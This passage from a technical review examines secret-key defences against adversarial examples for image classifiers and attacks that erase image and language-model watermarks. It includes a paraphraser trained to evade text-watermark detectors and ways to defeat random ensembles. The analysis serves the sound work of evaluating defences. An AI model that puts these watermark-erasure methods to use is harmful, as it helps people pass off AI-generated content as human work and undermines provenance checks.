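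The new step passes the input through one round of AES, a standard cipher, which replaces, moves and mixes the values in each 16-byte block. The first layer might have absorbed the moving, but the replacing and mixing are not linear in the byte values, and the mixing spreads a change in one byte to others in the block. The attacker trained 512 copies under different keys and seeds and attacked them jointly, but few of the resulting examples worked on the target. Those that did needed many changes, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that some were ordinary classification errors. Google has since put the defence into Gmail.

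This is the clearest case so far of a key that changes the function itself, because the same kind of joint attack had defeated earlier secrets. It remains unclear whether models that ignore the key make better substitutes than 512 keyed copies, which is the first question an evaluator would ask after seeing the LINAC results. Nasr and colleagues say that examples from unrelated models might still transfer. They also doubt that the method would work on harder tasks. File types differ so much that a network can tell them apart even after a round of encryption, and accuracy fell sharply when Nasr and colleagues used more rounds.

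### Robustness from computational hardness

A cipher's designer can often prove that anyone who breaks the system could also solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Such a proof gives more assurance than the failure of known attacks. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that a classifier can have this kind of guarantee, at least for learning problems that they constructed for the purpose.

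They start from any classification problem whose classifier is accurate but has adversarial examples, and they count the input positions that an attacker changes. They attach a digital signature to every input. A signature scheme has a private key for signing and a public key for checking, and nobody can feasibly sign a new message without the private key. The new classifier checks the signature first, rejects the input if the signature is invalid, and otherwise passes the input to the old classifier.

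An attacker who changes the input needs a new signature, which he can't produce in any realistic time. If he changes only the signature, the old classifier still receives the original input, so he gains nothing. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked. The adversarial examples therefore still exist, but finding them is as hard as forging a signature.

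This version has a flaw as a learning problem, because the learner must receive the checking key separately from the examples. Garg and colleagues fix this by generating a new pair of keys for every input and attaching the checking key to the input. But the attacker could then replace the attached key with his own and sign whatever he liked. To prevent this, they store the key in an error-correcting code, which spreads it over many positions. If any two valid encodings differ in at least 101 positions, the classifier can recover the original key after up to 50 changes, so an attacker limited to 40 changes can't replace it.

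The paper also proves a version for classifiers that can't refuse to answer, such as one that reads traffic signs. Attackers with limited computing power again almost never succeed, while attackers with unlimited power make the answers meaningless. The paper also proves a converse. If limited attackers do worse than unlimited ones on some problem whose examples are easy to generate, then there are problems that are hard to solve on average but whose solutions are easy to check.

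The construction relies on several things that an image classifier doesn't have:

- An honest party signs each input before the attacker gets to it. Ordinary photographs carry no signature, and if a camera did sign its pictures, it would also sign a picture of a road sign that someone had already altered.
- The input has room for a long, redundant code, and the budget limits how many positions the attacker changes. Under the L-infinity budgets common for images, he may change every pixel a little.
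- Forging a signature is a problem that cryptographers have good reason to think hard. Nobody has shown that fooling a model with block shuffling or LINAC would require solving any such problem, however many keys there are.

The secrets also have different roles. A keyed defence has a secret inside the classifier, and both the weights and the answers depend on it. Garg and colleagues' classifier contains no secret. Whoever generates the inputs holds the private keys, and the attacker may query the classifier freely.

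Signature checks and classifiers also have conflicting requirements. A signature check works because changing a single bit of a signed input makes the signature invalid. But a network can generalise to new photographs only if similar images remain similar after the secret step, and an attacker exploits that similarity. Nasr and colleagues met this conflict when additional rounds of AES reduced accuracy, as did Rusu and colleagues when longer fitting made LINAC more accurate but easier to attack. Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness can protect practical tasks such as image classification. Rusu and colleagues cite Garg and colleagues' proof in support of LINAC's approach, but still called the question an open problem in 2022.

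## Testing defences that use several keys

A defender can train several models, each under its own key, and combine their answers by vote. An attacker who discovers one key should then be able to directly attack only one model, and an adversarial example that fools a minority of the models should be outvoted. But an example that fools most of them still succeeds, and an attacker can find one without any of the keys if the models share weaknesses.

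When the defender trains the members separately, an attacker with the weights can search for each key separately. Finding five keys then takes only five times as long as finding one, and three are enough to control a majority vote of five members.

### What a vote adds

Suppose an adversarial image fools each of five members with probability p, and fooled members all give the same wrong label. The attack succeeds if it fools at least three. If the members fail independently, the probability of that is

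$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

For p = 0.2, this is 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003, or about 5.8%, so the vote cuts the success rate by more than two-thirds.

Now suppose the failures are strongly correlated. For 90% of images, the attack fools either all five members or none, and for the other 10%, the members fail independently. Each member still fails with probability p, the correlation between any two members' failures is 0.9, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.9p + 0.1P.

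| Success against each member | Against the vote, independent failures | Against the vote, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 18.6% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 39.2% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 60.8% |

When the members are correlated, the defender runs five models for almost no benefit. The last row also shows that voting helps the attacker once he can fool each member more than half the time.

A joint attack on several own-key copies may raise both p and the correlation. An evaluator who holds the keys should therefore count how many ensemble members each adversarial image fools. The papers on the ensembles below report results for each whole ensemble, but not how often its members failed together.

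### Secret signs in the frequency domain

In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues extended their earlier permutation defence to several "channels", each with its own secret transform and classifier. The system adds up the classifiers' scores and picks the class with the highest total. They first gave each channel a secret permutation of the whole image. On CIFAR-10, even with 25 such channels, the system had an error rate of 39%, compared with 21% for an ordinary classifier.

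They then applied the secret to the image's discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness to fine stripes. Each pattern has a coefficient, and reversing the coefficient's sign swaps the pattern's light and dark parts. A channel computes

$$f(x) = W^{-1} P\, W x$$

where W is the DCT and P is a diagonal matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1. Taran and colleagues divided the coefficients into four equal bands. They left the low-frequency band alone, and each channel flips secret signs in just one of the other three, which hold vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail. A band of a CIFAR-10 image has 16 × 16 coefficients, so each key has 256 bits.

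The table gives classification errors, in per cent, on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The Carlini–Wagner examples came from an ordinary network with no key.

| Defence | Clean | L2 | L0 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pixel permutation, 25 channels | 39 | 39.04 | 39.76 | 39.21 |
| Secret signs, 3 channels | 21.2 | 22.42 | 25.72 | 22.8 |
| Secret signs, 15 channels | 19.2 | 20.92 | 23.28 | 20.92 |
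| Bands set to zero, 3 channels | 21.1 | 23.28 | 27.08 | 23.27 |

The last row shows a version in which Taran and colleagues deleted each channel's band instead of flipping signs in it. The bands were fixed, so this version had no secret. Its errors under attack were still at most 1.4 points higher than those of three channels with secret signs, so the key contributed very little in this test.

*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020), a longer account of the same defence, reports that the adversarial examples also had little effect on a second ordinary network trained from a different random start. As in the 2018 tests, the attack stopped as soon as it had fooled the source model, so it was too weak to show more.

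The 2020 work also gave the attacker a complete copy of the multi-channel system with his own keys, which is the right kind of substitute. Examples made on the copy raised the defended system's error by no more than half a percentage point. But the only attack tested on the copy was OnePixel, which changed one, three or five pixels without using gradients. The 2020 system first replaces any pixel that differs too much from the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and this filter may have removed most of the changes before the keys had any effect. It may also explain why the OnePixel attacks that queried the defended system directly failed.

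An attacker could easily run PGD on such a copy, because flipping signs is a linear operation and he knows his own signs. *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* claims that no single perturbation can fool all the classifiers, but the design gives reason to doubt this. Two-thirds of the channels receive any given coefficient outside the low frequencies unaltered, and every channel receives the low frequencies unaltered, so an attacker could put his whole perturbation there. If he had also stolen the weights, he could use parametric bypass approximation (PBA) to fit a replacement with as few as 256 adjustable numbers per channel.

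### A vote behind one visible model

MaungMaung and Kiya designed their voting ensemble to resist attackers who query the service. The preprint *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) describes nine networks that each use block pixel shuffling under a different key. The front-end network uses 16 × 16 blocks, and the other eight use 2 × 2 blocks. Users see the front end's scores, but all nine networks vote on the final label.

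They ran three query attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Front end | Other eight | Clean accuracy | SPSA | NATTACK | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | None (single model) | 91.84 | 99.71 | 99.90 | 98.86 |
| 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 95.38 | 58.33 | 9.21 | 11.32 |
| 4 × 4 | 2 × 2 | 95.30 | 30.95 | 6.45 | 7.12 |
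| 8 × 8 | 2 × 2 | 95.31 | 17.39 | 1.46 | 3.46 |
| 16 × 16 | 2 × 2 | 95.56 | 8.90 | 1.73 | 0.82 |

The first row shows that an attacker who gets answers under the correct key almost always succeeds. The earlier work of AprilPyone and Kiya did not include this test, and its attacker queried only under his own key.

In the other four rows, only the front end changes, and the success rate of SPSA falls from 58.33% to 8.90%. All three attacks rely on scores, and users see only the front end's scores. These reveal less about the vote when the front end is less like the other eight networks. Much of the protection therefore comes from showing the attacker an unrepresentative model. The attacker can get around this by ignoring the scores and using the Boundary Attack, which needs only labels. The service has to return the voted label for the vote to be of any use. AprilPyone and Kiya did not run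 that attack. Ordinary users also get unreliable scores, since a single network with 16 × 16 shuffling is right only about 76% of the time.

They also did not try transferring examples from another model. Shuffling in 2 × 2 blocks changes an image so little that a network trained on such images loses only one point of clean accuracy. Examples made on Rusu and colleagues' best downloaded model fooled a classifier with 4 × 4 shuffling about 78% of the time. If they did as well against the eight 2 × 2 networks, the attacker would usually win the vote without sending any queries beforehand.

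The defender has to train and run nine networks. Three would give most of the benefit, with 83.69% accuracy under SPSA compared with 86.97% for nine.

### Drawing members at random

Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) took a different approach to query attacks in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They fine-tuned four copies of a public vision transformer, each on images shuffled in 16 × 16 blocks under its own key. For every query, the system randomly picks three or all four copies and averages their outputs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

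| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transformer, no key | 99.03 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| One keyed transformer | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Four keyed, always all four | 98.27 | 98.24 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Four keyed, three or four at random | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 | 76.29 |
| Five keyed, three to five at random | 98.23 | 98.18 | 80.08 | 79.85 |

On ImageNet at 4/255, the random ensemble of four had 79.75% clean accuracy and 66.33% under AutoAttack.

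The random ensemble of four was at least as accurate under APGD-CE as on clean images. The attacker's gradient was probably useless without the keys, so this result is weak evidence of how well the defence would resist an attacker who trains his own copies or fits a replacement for the shuffle.

The third and fourth rows show that the resistance to Square comes from the random selection, since four keyed members without it had almost no resistance. When the members vary from query to query, the loss also changes for reasons unrelated to the patch Square is testing, so Square keeps patches that don't help.

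But four members allow only five possible selections, so an attacker can remove the randomness by submitting the same image repeatedly. Write Tᵢ for the average output without member i, and A for the average of all four members, which is also the mean of the four Tᵢ. Member i's own output is then

$$m_i = 4A - 3T_i$$

Collecting all four Tᵢ takes about 10 queries on average if the five selections are equally likely, and about 17 if the system uses all four members half the time. The attacker can then run Square as if the ensemble were not random, using 10 to 17 times the usual number of queries. Iijima and colleagues report no test with repeated queries. They also report no test of a random ensemble of unkeyed models, which would show whether the keys add any protection against Square.

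Their most useful experiment measures accuracy after keys leak. Under APGD-CE, the four-member ensemble had 95.65% accuracy with one leaked key, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four. A member whose key has leaked is close to an own-key copy of the others, so the one-key result suggests that an attack on one member rarely fools the rest. The two-key result supports this. If the attacker fools only the two members whose keys he has, he succeeds whenever the system picks both of them and one other, and probably also when it picks all four, if his two members are more confident than the others. That would give a success rate of 60% to 75%, and the measured rate was about 72%. These members therefore seem to fail fairly independently under this attack, though a joint attack on many own-key copies might find weaknesses they share.

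Fine-tuning probably matters here, because a transformer's first layer can exactly cancel the shuffle when the blocks match its patches. Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models*, use this to hide images from a cloud server. They permute the first-layer weights of a public object detector to match the scrambled images. One version's average precision, a score out of 100, was 51.4 on ordinary images and 50.1 on scrambled ones. If a defender made an ensemble this way, its members would all compute the same function and fail together, so voting would not help. Anyone with the permuted weights could also find the key by comparing them with the public ones. An evaluator should try the same comparison on fine-tuned members.

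Iijima and colleagues rank their CIFAR-10 result above the best RobustBench entry they list, which scores 71.07%. The comparison favours their defence because attackers of the RobustBench models had the full gradient.

### Secret first layers on a public network

In response to Rusu and colleagues' PBA, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* keeps some of the weights secret. The defender freezes a public ConvMixer network except for its first layer (the patch embedding) and its last (the classifier head). For each of five keys, the defender retrains these two layers on images shuffled in 7 × 7 blocks, using only one pass over the ImageNet training set. For each incoming image, the system picks one key at random and uses the matching layers. Clean accuracy was 71.55%, compared with 80.15% for the public network.

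The designers ran AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 on the public network and on one own-key copy. The defended model's accuracy was 64.74% on the examples from the public network and 70.05% on those from the copy. The designers then had the attacker prepare several pairs of secret layers under his own keys and average his gradients over them. With one, three and five keys, he succeeded on 8.46%, 10.93% and 14.77% of the images that the defended model had classified correctly. The rate was still rising at five keys, and each additional key would take the attacker only one more pass over the data. Some of these successes may not be due to the attack, because a system that changes keys at random can give two different answers for the same clean image. The designers did not control for this by submitting the clean images a second time.

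Picking one member at random is also weaker than voting if the attacker can resubmit an image. An example that fools only one of the five pairs of layers would fail against voting, but it succeeds 20% of the time when the defence picks a pair at random. After ten submissions, the chance of at least one success is 89%.

The designers therefore tested own-key ensembles. They describe a service that potentially hostile users can query, but they report no test of PBA or of any attack that queries the defended model. The original PBA needs the secret layers' weights, which their attacker doesn't have. Someone who copied the entire model could run PBA by fitting a 147 × 147 matrix for each key. An attacker who sees only the model's answers could train his own first and last layers to reproduce them. He could take the other layers from the public network, so he would have to learn fewer than 0.9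 million of the model's 21.1 million weights.

### The public model as a substitute

MaungMaung and the same two colleagues next built an ImageNet defence on a public vision transformer. They intended it for fleets in which every device has a different key, so a test with a copy that uses the attacker's own key also approximates an attacker who has opened one device. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for both sources. The public model scored 85.10% on clean images.

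| Fine-tuning | Block size | Clean | Examples from the public model | Examples from an own-key copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4 × 4 | 83.40 | 78.76 | 81.45 |
| All weights | 8 × 8 | 82.62 | 78.84 | 80.68 |
| All weights | 16 × 16 | 82.02 | 78.69 | 79.58 |
| LoRA | 4 × 4 | 81.12 | 78.44 | 51.56 |
| LoRA | 8 × 8 | 79.94 | 78.69 | 7.62 |
| LoRA | 16 × 16 | 79.71 | 78.96 | 0.73 |

Against the fully fine-tuned models, attacks made on the public model worked slightly better than those made on an own-key copy, but neither worked well. Against the LoRA models with 16 × 16 blocks, attacks made on the public model had almost no effect, while those made on an own-key copy succeeded on nearly every image. A tester who had tried only the public model would have approved a defence that an attacker could defeat across the whole fleet after opening one device.

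MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the LoRA first layer doesn't fully capture the shuffle, but they leave the cause open. Exact cancellation is an unlikely explanation, because undoing a random permutation of 768 values would require a change of far higher rank than the 16 they allowed. The model still classifies shuffled images well, so it has adapted to them somehow. The first check is whether the result holds for several pairs of independently chosen keys.

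The figures for the public model probably understate the risk, because AutoAttack transferred much less well than PGD in Rusu and colleagues' tests. MaungMaung and colleagues report no results for PGD or for an adversarially trained source model.

### Attacks still to run

The designers themselves ran all the tests described above. The table lists the attacks they report for each defence.

| Defence | Public or unkeyed source | Own-key copies | Answers under the correct keys | PBA |
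|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret DCT signs | Carlini–Wagner, PGD | OnePixel | OnePixel | Not reported |
| Voting ensemble | Not reported | Not reported | SPSA, NATTACK, Square | Not reported |
| Random ensemble | Not reported | Only through leaked keys | Square, without repeated queries | Not reported |
| Secret patch embeddings | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, up to five keys | Not reported | Not reported |
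| ImageNet transformer | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, one key | Not reported | Not reported |

Most of the gaps would take modest resources to fill. MaungMaung and colleagues needed 15 hours on four A100 processors to fine-tune all the weights of one ImageNet model, and 20 hours on one A100 to fine-tune it with LoRA. Ten own-key copies would take 600 processor-hours with full fine-tuning, or 200 with LoRA. Running PGD on a downloaded, adversarially trained model requires no training, and none of these designers reports having tried it.

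## The same test applied to watermark detectors

A keyed watermark is a hidden signal that a provider puts into the images or text its model generates, so that a detector with a secret key can recognise them later. The method is public. The attacker is a user who wants to pass the model's output off as a photograph or as human writing. He must edit the output so that the detector misses the watermark, without spoiling the content. Like an attacker on a keyed classifier, he can generate his own key and practise against a detector that uses it.

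One of the text watermarks that Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, attacked shows how detection works. Before the model writes each token (a word or part of one), the key and the three previous tokens pseudorandomly mark half the vocabulary as green. The model then favours green tokens. A detector with the key works out the same green lists and counts. In ordinary text about half the tokens are green by chance, so for G green tokens out of T, the score

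$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

measures how far the count is above chance. A provider who accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary texts flags any score above about 2.33. A watermarked passage about *Don Quixote* had 463 green tokens out of 504, a score of 18.8.

### One own key against five image watermarks

Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, assumed an attacker who knows the method but not the key or the hidden message. The attacker also has a public image generator that is weaker than the provider's. In their tests, the attacker had an early version of Stable Diffusion and the provider had a later one. The attacker uses the weaker generator to make a single key and a matching differentiable detector.

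They used this detector in two attacks. The first adds noise to the image, with a limit on how much each pixel can change. The second passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The attacker first tunes the autoencoder so that his own detector can no longer recover the message but the image looks the same. The table gives the result of the better attack on each watermark. The detector's threshold is set to flag 1% of unmarked images. The last column is LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, which is 0 for identical images.

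| Watermark | Better attack | Images still detected, % | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Noise, 2/255 | 5.2 | 0.032 |
| WDM | Autoencoder | 2.0 | 0.056 |
| DWT | Autoencoder | 0.8 | 0.077 |
| DWT-SVD | Autoencoder | 1.9 | 0.075 |
| RivaGAN | Autoencoder | 6.3 | 0.073 |

These figures are averages over three secret keys. The attack took less than one hour on one graphics processor, and Lukas and colleagues saw no new artefacts in the rebuilt images. Practising on the attacker's own key mattered, since an untuned autoencoder defeated only DWT, and blurring, cropping and JPEG compression were ineffective.

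The noise attack is closer to the tests on classifiers because it limits how much each pixel can change. Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the random noise that the generator starts from, failed at 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit of 8/255. WDM and RivaGAN withstood noise up to 10/255. Lukas and colleagues think these two methods' keys are more random, so the attacker's key and the provider's tend to hide the message in different places. They consider it a design flaw if an attack succeeds with a single key, because "the key seems to have little impact".

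### A hundred substitute detectors

In those tests, making a new WDM key meant training a new encoder and decoder from scratch, so the key was in effect a private network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of secret in *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*. Their attacker can't query the detector and doesn't know its architecture, the message length or the training images. The attacker trains up to 100 encoder–decoder pairs on other images, then looks for one change to a watermarked image that makes all of those decoders misread the message.

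Earlier attacks with a single substitute had mostly failed, and in the paper's comparison most existing attacks never evaded detection. With 100 substitutes, the new attack evaded detection more than 85% of the time for every architecture and message length tested. The attack had to target the substitutes jointly, because finding a separate change for each one and averaging the changes failed.

In a further test on five watermarking methods, the attacker used HiDDeN and StegaStamp substitutes and evaded detection at least 77% of the time. Two of the five methods had a mathematical guarantee that they would withstand small changes, but the attack made larger changes than the guarantee covered.

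The changes were large by the standards of the classifier tests. Against the easiest target, 40 substitutes achieved 100% evasion, and the largest pixel change in each image averaged 9% of the pixel range, or about 23/255. The limit on this change was 25%, or about 64/255, for harder targets. Average structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images, stayed above 0.92. Hu, Jiang and colleagues report 6.5 hours of training and three minutes per image on one processor. The training time may be for one substitute rather than all of them, since they list 17 hours for an earlier attack that used only one.

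### Paraphrasers trained on the attacker's own keys

Diaa and colleagues test an attacker who knows the watermarking method but has no watermarked text from the provider, access to its detector or copy of its model. The attacker watermarks the output of a small open model under many random keys, then trains a paraphraser to produce rewordings that read well and that the attacker's own detectors miss. Collecting 7,000 examples and training on them took less than seven processor-hours and cost under $10.

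The table shows their results for a watermark called Exp on text from Llama 3.1 70B, a model at least ten times the size of the attacker's. A language model graded the text's quality from 0 to 1.

| Paraphraser | Watermark it trained against | Evasion, % | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words, synonyms or contractions | None | Under 20 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 61.8 | – |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | None | 86.1 | 0.837 |
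| Llama 2 7B | Binary | 90.9 | 0.853 |
| Llama 2 7B | Inverse | 97.6 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Exp | 97.3 | 0.846 |

The attacker gains little from knowing which watermark the provider uses. In tests on a smaller provider model, the evasion rate was at least 96.6% when he trained against the provider's watermark and at least 94.3% when he trained against a different one. Diaa and colleagues suggest this is because all the watermarks tested work on individual tokens.

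These rates are close to the maximum of 99%, because a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags 1% of text that has no watermark. Some signal survives, though. The detector's p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, so its median for unmarked text is 0.5. After the trained paraphraser, the median for 500-token texts was about 0.4. If the remaining signal is spread evenly, the z-score grows with the square root of the length, and a typical text would need roughly 42,000 tokens to cross the 1% threshold, compared with about 170 before the attack. A provider that can link many texts to one account might still catch a heavy user.

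Making the mark stronger hardly helped. Doubling the push towards green tokens lowered evasion by a matching paraphraser only from 97% to 96%, while the quality of the watermarked text fell from 0.95 to 0.71. (This assumes that two column headings in the published results are swapped. As printed, watermarked text would evade detection 95% of the time before any attack and have a quality of zero.)

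The quality scores are somewhat suspect because the main grader compares a text with the user's prompt, not with the text before paraphrasing, so it can overlook lost content. The *Don Quixote* passage mentioned windmills, a puppet play and a barber. The trained paraphraser dropped all three, while the untrained one kept at least the windmills and the puppets. Diaa and colleagues themselves call such grading imperfect and noisy.

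### Why the attacker's own keys are enough

Both Lukas and colleagues and Diaa and colleagues set the attacker the same goal. Write A for the edit, x for content watermarked under the attacker's key k′, p for the detector's p-value and Q for quality. The attacker looks for

$$\max_A \; \mathbb{E}_{k',\,x}\left[\,p(A(x), k') + Q(A(x), x)\,\right]$$

The attacker averages over keys he draws himself. If the provider drew its key by the same public procedure, that key is one more draw. An edit that defeats the detector under 97% of fresh keys therefore has about a 97% chance of defeating it under the provider's key, apart from differences between the two generators. The same reasoning applies to keyed classifiers, though the two cases may differ in whether any acceptable edit works under nearly all keys.

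For the green-list watermark, such an edit exists. Suppose a paraphrase replaces a random share r of the tokens. A token is sure to keep its colour only if it and the three tokens before it all survive, which has probability

$$(1-r)^4$$

Otherwise its colour is redrawn at random with even odds, whatever the key. Replacing 30% of the tokens leaves about 24% of the signal and cuts the *Don Quixote* score from 18.8 to about 4.5, which the detector still flags. Replacing half leaves 6%, for a score of about 1.2. The actual paraphrases scored 4.5 before the paraphraser was trained and −1.9 after. Diaa and colleagues found that training made the paraphraser change more tokens and reuse fewer of the original phrases.

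Erasing a mark is also easier than making a classifier err. With a 30-bit image watermark and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector flags an image when at least 26 bits match the provider's message, so the attacker only has to spoil any five. (The detectors that Hu, Jiang and colleagues attacked also flag an image when almost every bit is wrong, so the attacker must not spoil too many.) An unmarked image matches about 15 bits by chance. Almost every message the detector could read therefore counts as unmarked, and the attacker only has to move the image back towards that typical result. A classifier, by contrast, normally still recognises a cat in a photograph after small changes, so an attacker has to find an exception.

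Garg and colleagues' classifier rejects an input with a broken signature, whereas a watermark detector treats an image with a broken mark as genuine. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes a scheme that hides a digital signature in the watermark. The signature stops an attacker from forging a mark, but erasing one doesn't require a valid signature.

Part of the contrast with shuffled-image classifiers comes from the rules of the tests. An autoencoder or a paraphraser may change everything as long as the result looks or reads well, whereas attackers on those classifiers could change each pixel by no more than 8/255, or less in some tests. Under a comparable limit, an attack using a single key of the attacker's own defeated Tree-Ring but not WDM or RivaGAN, a much less one-sided result. Rusu and colleagues also attacked their ten copies of LINAC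 separately, while the watermark attack that relied on many substitutes worked only when it targeted them jointly. A fair comparison would give the attacker on block shuffling or LINAC a hundred copies made with the attacker's own keys, a joint attack, and a limit on visible quality loss instead of pixel changes.

### Replies from watermark designers

Lukas and colleagues argued that if keys are random enough, an attacker should gain nothing from a single key of their own. This may be right, but the later attackers got past random keys and private networks by using more keys and networks of their own.

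Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, object that most recent neural watermarks have no secret key. They also argue that researchers confuse two problems: whether an attacker can work out the key from marked images, and whether he can fool the network that reads the mark. Their scheme, Secure Neural Watermarking, addresses the first. A public network learns to write any direction in a 768-dimensional space into an image and to read it back. The key is a secret rotation that converts message bits into a direction. At full message length all directions are equally common, so an attacker can't learn anything about the rotation from principal component analysis of marked images, however many he collects.

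Their own formula suggests that the key gives little protection against erasure. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the direction written and the direction read. At full message length, and if the disturbance is otherwise random, the detector reads each bit correctly with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The rotation does not appear. At ρ = 0.9 the detector gets 98% of the bits right, enough for a message of about 660 bits, close to the maximum of 656 that they report. At ρ = 0.1 it gets 54% right, and fewer than four bits of information remain. An attacker with the public network can see which direction it reads and look for a small change to the image that turns it, under any key.

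Gesny and Giboulot treat this attack as a problem for adversarial machine learning and leave it out of scope. They point out that it yields one change for one image, whereas a stolen key compromises the whole system. That is a good reason to treat forgery separately, but it is less convincing for erasure, because an attacker can reuse a tuned autoencoder or paraphraser on everything the provider's model produces. The erasure attacks in their main results are blind ones that repaint the image with a diffusion model. Under those attacks, the scheme kept about 2.5 times as much information as the strongest earlier system.

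Other designers describe an attacker who lacks only the key more often than they test against one. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows the general method but not the key, yet its definition of robustness covers only common image transformations. *PURA* (2026), a text watermark, explicitly allows the attacker to build substitute watermarking systems from the public specification. Its claim that the message can be recovered applies only if enough evidence survives the editing, and a trained paraphraser is designed to remove that evidence.

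*CoreMark* (2025) is a watermark for text documents. Its designers explained how it works to three volunteers, withheld the embedding parameters and the message, and asked them to remove the mark. The detector could still read it in most cases, but three people are a far weaker test than a paraphraser trained on 7,000 examples. The designers also calculate that each extra bit halves the chance of guessing the key, but none of the attacks above involved guessing a key.
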